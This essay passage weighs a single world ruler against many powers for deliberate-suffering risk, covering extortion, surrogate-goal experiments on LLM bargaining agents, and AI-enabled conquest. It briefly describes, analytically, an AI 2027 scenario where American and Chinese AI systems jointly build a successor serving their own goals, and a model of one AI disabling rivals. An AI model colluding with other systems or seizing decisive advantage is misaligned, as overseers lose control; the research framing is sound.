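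The argument follows Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler would live in a state of war. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that any discussion of humanity's future in space should include s-risks, but calls Torres's Hobbesian picture largely flawed and unpersuasive. It accuses Torres of mixing several speculative scenarios and neglecting what may happen once intelligent life is no longer biological. It also objects that arguing against diversity in space comes close to arguing against diversity itself, with totalitarian implications. This last point will be familiar to people who want many powers to avoid a world tyranny.

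Fearon's work suggests a further objection. Without a common authority, nothing stops states from using force, but both sides lose something when they do, so one still has to explain why they wouldn't reach a deal. Great distances make both of his explanations more plausible, because news of a neighbour would be badly out of date and it would be very hard to check whether the neighbour was keeping a treaty.

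Distance also makes coercion less useful. A demand sent a thousand light years gets no answer for two thousand years, and a threatener who wants a planet's resources may find it easier to use its own. A threat on that timescale would be believable only from a power whose goals stayed fixed for thousands of years. That may be possible, since people have proposed ways for AI to give institutions such stability, but most threats would probably be between close neighbours, as they are now. Torres is also mostly worried about war, in which much of the suffering would be a side effect. That suffering counts against a divided world, but it doesn't belong in T.

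### Costs, punishment and refusal

Refusal and retaliation both make threats less worthwhile. If a threatener gains 10 when the target gives in and loses 1 when it carries out the threat, targets have to refuse more than 91% of the time before the threat stops being worthwhile. If retaliation raises the loss to 10, they only have to refuse more than half the time.

The rulers who make threats may not bear that cost themselves. Fearon leaves out cases in which leaders benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, but he does so only to keep his question narrow and thinks these cases are very important in practice. Retaliation in kind also causes more suffering. If a humane power answers every massacre by massacring the other side's people, it will face fewer threats, but each one carried out will lead to twice the harm.

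If one of ten powers threatened another, the remaining eight could punish the threatener. Governments seldom rescue another government's victims, but they may be more willing to punish extortion, since any of them could be the next target. A power that mistreats victims only in its own territory, as Alice would, looks much more like an ordinary domestic tyrant, and the others may ignore it for the same reasons they usually ignore such tyrants.

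A target can also refuse on principle to give in to threats. If everyone knew that Bob never gives in, nobody would gain by threatening him. But Alice has to know this before she commits to a threat. If she commits because she thinks Bob will give in, and Bob commits to refusing because he thinks Alice will have heard that he never does, she carries out the threat and the animals suffer. Bob would also need to decide what counts as a threat. A neighbour that says it will stop selling grain unless he lowers his tariffs may be extorting him or just bargaining.

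Compassion makes it harder to keep a policy of refusing to give in to threats. A government that refuses a ransom has to watch its citizens die, and some governments publicly refuse but pay in private. If the threat is to torture a million people, an official who cares about them will be under enormous pressure to make an exception, and threateners will know it.

### Redirecting a threat to something harmless

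Tobias Baumann proposed a different response in 2017. A person who delegates decisions to an agent can give it a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a threatener can target without doing any real harm. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses, she burns it and Bob loses nothing.

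Oesterheld and Conitzer later described surrogate goals as one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever they would otherwise have done. Unlike a policy of never giving in, surrogate goals leave Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to resist them, and they don't require anyone to work out what a fair deal would be. A humane power could apply the idea to cruelty by having its negotiators treat some harmless act, such as destroying worthless rocks, as just as bad as torturing prisoners.

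Alice has to believe that the agent cares as much about the harmless act as the harmful one. If she doubts it, she will go back to the original threat. Even if she believes it, she may have no preference between the two threats, so Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one. The risk is that a threatener who hasn't understood the arrangement will make the harmful threat anyway, and the agent will be more likely to refuse than before.

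Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first experiments with surrogate goals. They produced 101 scenarios with an AI model's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company says it will burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers asked each model about each scenario 20 times. They compared how often it gave in to the ordinary threat before they tried to give it the surrogate goal with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards. The closer the two rates, the better the surrogate goal was working.

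Telling a model to adopt the goal worked badly. Further training on example answers (fine-tuning) worked much better, and so did splitting the task into three requests. These asked the model to decide whether the text contained a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and then respond to the rewritten version without any mention of surrogate goals.

The researchers also used 1,216 other scenarios to check whether the models began acting to prevent money from being burned when nobody was threatening anyone. The three-step method changed the chance that a model would act to save the money by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The three-step method also had little or no effect on general tests of ability, so the researchers favour it overall.

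These results show that an agent can treat a harmless threat much as it would treat a real one, but they are weak evidence on whether this would work between great powers. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others of that period, now several generations old. In early trials some of them never gave in to any threat, and even the more capable ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to write instructions to prevent this. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a government has many other options. Most importantly, nobody played Alice, the threatener, so the experiments didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat.

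Harmless threats might also change how the two sides bargain. If Bob loses nothing by refusing, he may be tempted to have his agent refuse more often, and if Alice expects less trouble, she may demand more. Either change could make the other side withdraw from the arrangement. The arrangement also assumes that the threatener wants only the prize. A fanatic who thinks the hostages deserve to suffer gains something from hurting them that burning money wouldn't give him.

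If surrogate goals redirected half of the threats that powers would otherwise carry out, T would halve. Surrogate goals seem most likely to help when calculating powers negotiate through AI agents that can inspect each other. They seem least likely to help between human rulers, who can't easily choose what they care about or prove it to anyone.

### Factions inside a singleton

A singleton has no rival powers, but it may contain factions that want different things. Fearon notes that the central government of a well-ordered state can punish organised violence, which rules it out as a strategy or at least makes it very dangerous. If ten factions were inclined to threaten each other as often as ten independent powers, but the police stopped nine threats in ten, T would fall from 0.9% to 0.09%. Factions would probably also control fewer resources than independent powers.

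The advantage depends on the state being well ordered. Kidnappers and extortionists operate even in rich countries with strong police forces, and when a government breaks down, its factions may become armed rivals with potential hostages nearby. A singleton that met an alien civilisation would also have a rival again, and neither would have shaped the other's values.

Some threats might be legal. Suppose a party in a world parliament holds the deciding votes on the treatment of animals or digital minds. It could threaten to vote for their mistreatment unless a more compassionate party supported its budget. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that factions with very different values would necessarily agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that any such system would last. A party that expects to gain from threats has a reason to oppose a law against them.

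A sole ruler may also threaten his own subjects. In August 1941 Stalin ordered the arrest of the families of Soviet officers who surrendered, to make other officers fight. Such a ruler already counts as cruel in the model, so this suffering falls under p₁, the chance that a sole ruler is cruel, and does not change T.

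## Does a divided world stay divided?

The comparison so far has assumed that a world with one ruler or ten would stay that way forever. But one of the ten may conquer the rest, all ten may merge, or a world state may break apart. Choosing a divided world today therefore also means choosing whatever it later becomes.

### Postponing the choice of a ruler

Suppose a divided world has a 5% chance per century of falling under one power. The chance that it is still divided after twenty centuries is 0.95^20, or 36%, so 64% of such worlds would have fallen under one power by then.

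Someone who dreads worldwide cruelty above all wants to know how likely a cruel sole ruler is. If a permanent ruler of the world were picked at random today, the risk would be 1%. If the world stays divided for now, and the eventual conqueror is no more likely to be cruel than the average actor, the risk within twenty centuries is 64% of 1%, or 0.64%.

But conquerors gain power by winning wars, and in an earlier example a ruler who took sole power by force had a 4.8% chance of being cruel. If the same chance applies here, the risk of a cruel sole ruler within twenty centuries is 3.1%, three times the risk when chance picked the ruler at the start.

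| Chance of a takeover per century | Worlds under one ruler after twenty centuries | Division raises the risk of a cruel sole ruler if conquerors are at least this many times as likely to be cruel as the average actor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 50 |
| 1% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 5% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 88% | 1.1 |

Over longer periods, every figure in the last column moves towards 1. The 5% is a placeholder, and the real chance surely varies from century to century.

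Delaying conquest has some value in itself. If the chance of conquest is 5% per century, a world that starts out divided stays divided for almost thirteen of the twenty centuries on average. If suffering is proportional to power, outsiders prevent 5% of it and nobody carries out threats, the expected suffering over the whole period is 0.97% of the maximum with an average conqueror and 2.3% with one who has a 4.8% chance of being cruel. With a randomly chosen permanent ruler, it would be 1%.

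A ruler who takes power without conquest may also be less likely to be cruel than one chosen at random. In the same example, a ruler who came to power by treaty, election or commercial success had a 0.5% chance of being cruel. People who block a world treaty because they fear a singleton could be accepting the 3.1% risk instead of the 0.5% one, though a government founded by treaty could also be captured later.

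Singletons might fall apart too. The Mongol Empire began to split into rival khanates in 1260, 33 years after Genghis Khan's death. If a divided world unites with probability m per century and a united one breaks up with probability s, the long-run share of time under one power is m/(m + s), the same formula used earlier for captured governments. China was under one power for 56% of the time between AD 0 and 1800. If AI made a singleton permanent, s would be zero, and even a small fixed chance of unification would eventually put the world under one power.

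### Why one order might form

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that the world will become a single state, and guessed that this would take about 200 years. Jebari and Adler summarise his reasoning in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025). People and groups want others to recognise them as having a legitimate standing of their own, and sometimes give up their safety for it. Unequal recognition doesn't last, because those who lack equal standing keep struggling for it, and because their superiors get little satisfaction from the respect of people they look down on.

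Once states recognise each other, they stop trying to destroy each other and band together against the few that still attack their neighbours. But any state can leave such an arrangement, so recognition stays insecure until a world state can enforce it. Wendt allows for setbacks, but thinks every other arrangement eventually breaks down.

If he is right, the sole power will be one that respects all its citizens, and p₁, the chance that a sole ruler is cruel, will be close to zero. The argument is weakest on this point because it assumes that suppressing people's struggle for recognition takes too much effort to continue forever. Yet subjects have rarely overthrown the most totalitarian regimes, and loyal machines would make suppression easier. A ruler who wants his victims to suffer also doesn't need their respect.

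Jebari and Adler write about human extinction rather than cruelty. They find a similar tendency in all three main schools of international relations, and call the result a "world system of governance", meaning institutions that settle disputes, build trust and reduce rivalry between great powers. Wendt belongs to one of these schools, the constructivists, who think that ideas such as honour and recognition shape what states do.

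Realists hold that states without a common authority put their own security first. After 1945, some of them concluded that nuclear weapons had changed what security requires, since even a small state could now destroy a large one. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that the result would be either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Neither has happened in nearly eighty years. Deudney, another realist, proposes that several separate authorities should have to agree before anyone can use such weapons, with no world state above them.

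Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to bind states together until war becomes practically impossible, as it has within the European Union. Trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. Jebari and Adler take this growth as a sign that a world system, if one is coming, will arrive within centuries rather than millennia.

These outcomes are much alike for preventing extinction, because each would make war between great powers less likely, but they differ greatly for deliberate suffering. A world state with a monopoly of force is a singleton, and whoever captured it would control everything. A union like the EU lets its members keep their own armies and police and leave if they choose, as Britain did. Under the variance argument, such a union counts as a world of many powers, so the agreement between the three schools gives less reason to expect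 a singleton than it seems to.

The realist John Mearsheimer doubts that the world can unite. He thinks states won't submit to institutions that mainly serve the powerful, and that oceans make it too hard for one state to conquer the others. Jebari and Adler dispute the point about oceans. They argue that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks have made distance much less of an obstacle than it was for the British Empire, which they think came closest to dominating the world.

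### A lead large enough to conquer

Advanced AI might make conquest possible where treaties fail. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let one power dominate the world completely. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, applies the idea to a country that might become able to disable other countries' armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, with minimal retaliation. According to the essay, it is implausible that several groups could hold such an advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench themselves.

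This would select for ruthlessness. Suppose cruel holders always use the advantage and humane ones use it one time in five. If new holders keep appearing until one uses it, the eventual sole ruler has a 4.8% chance of being cruel, the same as the conqueror above.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft includes a model of when the first powerful AI system would defeat its rivals. The first system tries to disable later ones before they can protect themselves. It succeeds if

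**attack time < lag + defence time**

where the lag is how far the second system trails the first. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 60, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3 (in days, say), and the first system almost certainly wins. In another, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and its chance is about 0.3%.

If both systems need the same amount of time to become powerful, that time drops out of the formula. Slow progress therefore prevents a single winner only if it shortens the lag or gives rivals time to prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences. In cyberwarfare, an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, although a defender with enough resources can find and repair nearly all weaknesses.

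### Why division might last

Rival powers have existed throughout recorded history. Even American dominance after the Cold War was no real exception, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, because North Korea and Iran kept their sovereignty and their nuclear programmes. But no past conqueror had the means to govern the whole Earth, so their failures are weak evidence that a conqueror with those means would also fail. Political units have also become fewer and larger, from many thousands of tribes and chiefdoms to about 200 states.

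Nuclear weapons make conquest harder because an attacker would have to find and disable every rival's missiles, including those on submarines, before anyone could fire them. In the model, this lengthens the attack time. Distance could protect settlements in space if defence there takes far fewer resources than attack, but this would keep power divided only if more than one power had settlements there.

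Competition between AI developers is the most recent evidence. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, its Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held the longest lead, about a year from its release in March 2023. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

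These figures overstate how evenly power is spread. They count models, so a company replacing its own leading model counts as a change of lead. Rival companies also share a government. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. If the US government took control of the American companies, the relevant lag would be between the two countries.

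Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked an audience of about a hundred people, about 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to fully automate its AI research would be. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answer was about three months, and that the company would give up only a third of that lead for safety. A show of hands is weak evidence, and three months may matter more than it sounds. If automation made research ten times as fast, the leader would make as much progress before its rivals caught up as it used to make in two and a half years.

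Theft could shorten the lag. In AI 2027, a scenario also written by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, China steals the leading American model and stays nearly level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Poor security would then keep power divided but lead to an arms race.

### What forecasters expect

The 74% chance of a divided world mentioned earlier comes from the Metaculus question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), where a multipolar world is the only alternative to a singleton. The question opened in November 2023 and is due to settle by 2050. The forecast for a multipolar world was close to 50% in 2024, 67% on 30 August 2025 and 74% on 16 January 2026. Few people take part, with 54 forecasters listed on one copy of the page from when the forecast stood at 50%.

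Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, quotes the rule for settling what appears to be the same question. The answer is yes if, within five years of the first transformative AI, the most powerful AI system accounts for more than half of world economic output. AI counts as transformative if it raises economic growth to 20 to 30% a year.

This tests market share, whereas Bostrom's definition is about supremacy. The answer could be yes in a world of 200 independent governments that all used the same company's system, and no under a world dictator who ran his state on three systems.

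Questions worded differently get very different forecasts. In late 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) gave a 7% chance that one would do so five years after AGI arrives. The price in *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, a play-money market with 18 traders, implied a 64% chance that one system would become more powerful than any single government.

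We can also learn little about later centuries from a five-year window. If the world has a 74% chance of still being divided after advanced AI arrives, and a 5% chance of takeover in each century after that, the chance that it is still divided twenty centuries later is 27%. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, perhaps because defence has become much easier than attack, the chance is 73%, and whether the world stays divided would depend almost entirely on what happens when advanced AI arrives.

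### Between one power and many

Many possible worlds are neither a singleton nor a set of equal rivals. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that rulers' characters are independent and that suffering is proportional to power. T, the suffering from threats that powers carry out, depends on the earlier assumptions, including the extreme one that a threatener uses everything it has.

| Arrangement | Variance, compared with one ruler | Number of equal rulers with the same variance | T |
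|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Two equal powers | 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| One power with half the world, nine sharing the rest | 28% | 3.6 | 0.9% |
| Ten equal powers | 10% | 10 | 0.9% |

**A hegemon** is a power much stronger than any other but unable to overrule them all. The case for many powers still applies in a world with a hegemon, but less strongly. The hegemon's victims have somewhere to flee, and small states with nuclear weapons can defy it, which can be good or bad. But the variance depends mostly on the hegemon's character. The table understates this because other governments tend to copy the strongest one. The hegemon is also the most likely conqueror, so if one power does take over the world, people will probably know in advance whose values will prevail.

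**Two equal powers** still leave half of a sole ruler's variance, and more if they provoke each other into cruelty. With the correlation of 0.66 from the earlier example of provocation, they count as only 1.2 independent rulers. Victims of one power have only one other place to go and one possible rescuer, which is as strong as their oppressor. Each power does face only one rival, which limits the number of threats, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought such worlds more stable than those with many great powers. But one decisive victory could end the division. A two-power world therefore has much of a singleton's risk, with little of the protection that many powers give.

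Rivals bound by an agreement that none can leave act as one power on everything it covers. The case against a singleton applies to those matters, because a mistake in the terms reaches everyone and may be permanent. In one ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor to keep the peace, but the successor serves the systems' own goals rather than those of the two countries. On matters the agreement leaves out, the case for many powers still holds.

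Suppose ten powers agree never to attack, threaten or interfere with each other. T and the chance of conquest both fall to zero. Worldwide tyranny becomes nearly impossible, because all ten rulers would have to be cruel. But if each founder has a 1% chance of being cruel (p = 1%), there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of them is. The agreement would then permanently secure his territory and bar the other powers from rescuing his victims.

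An enforceable ban on torture would do far better, but only if the powers agree on it before any of them has a cruel ruler. If each generation brings ten new rulers whose characters are independent, the chance that none of the ten powers has yet had a cruel ruler falls to about 37% after ten generations.
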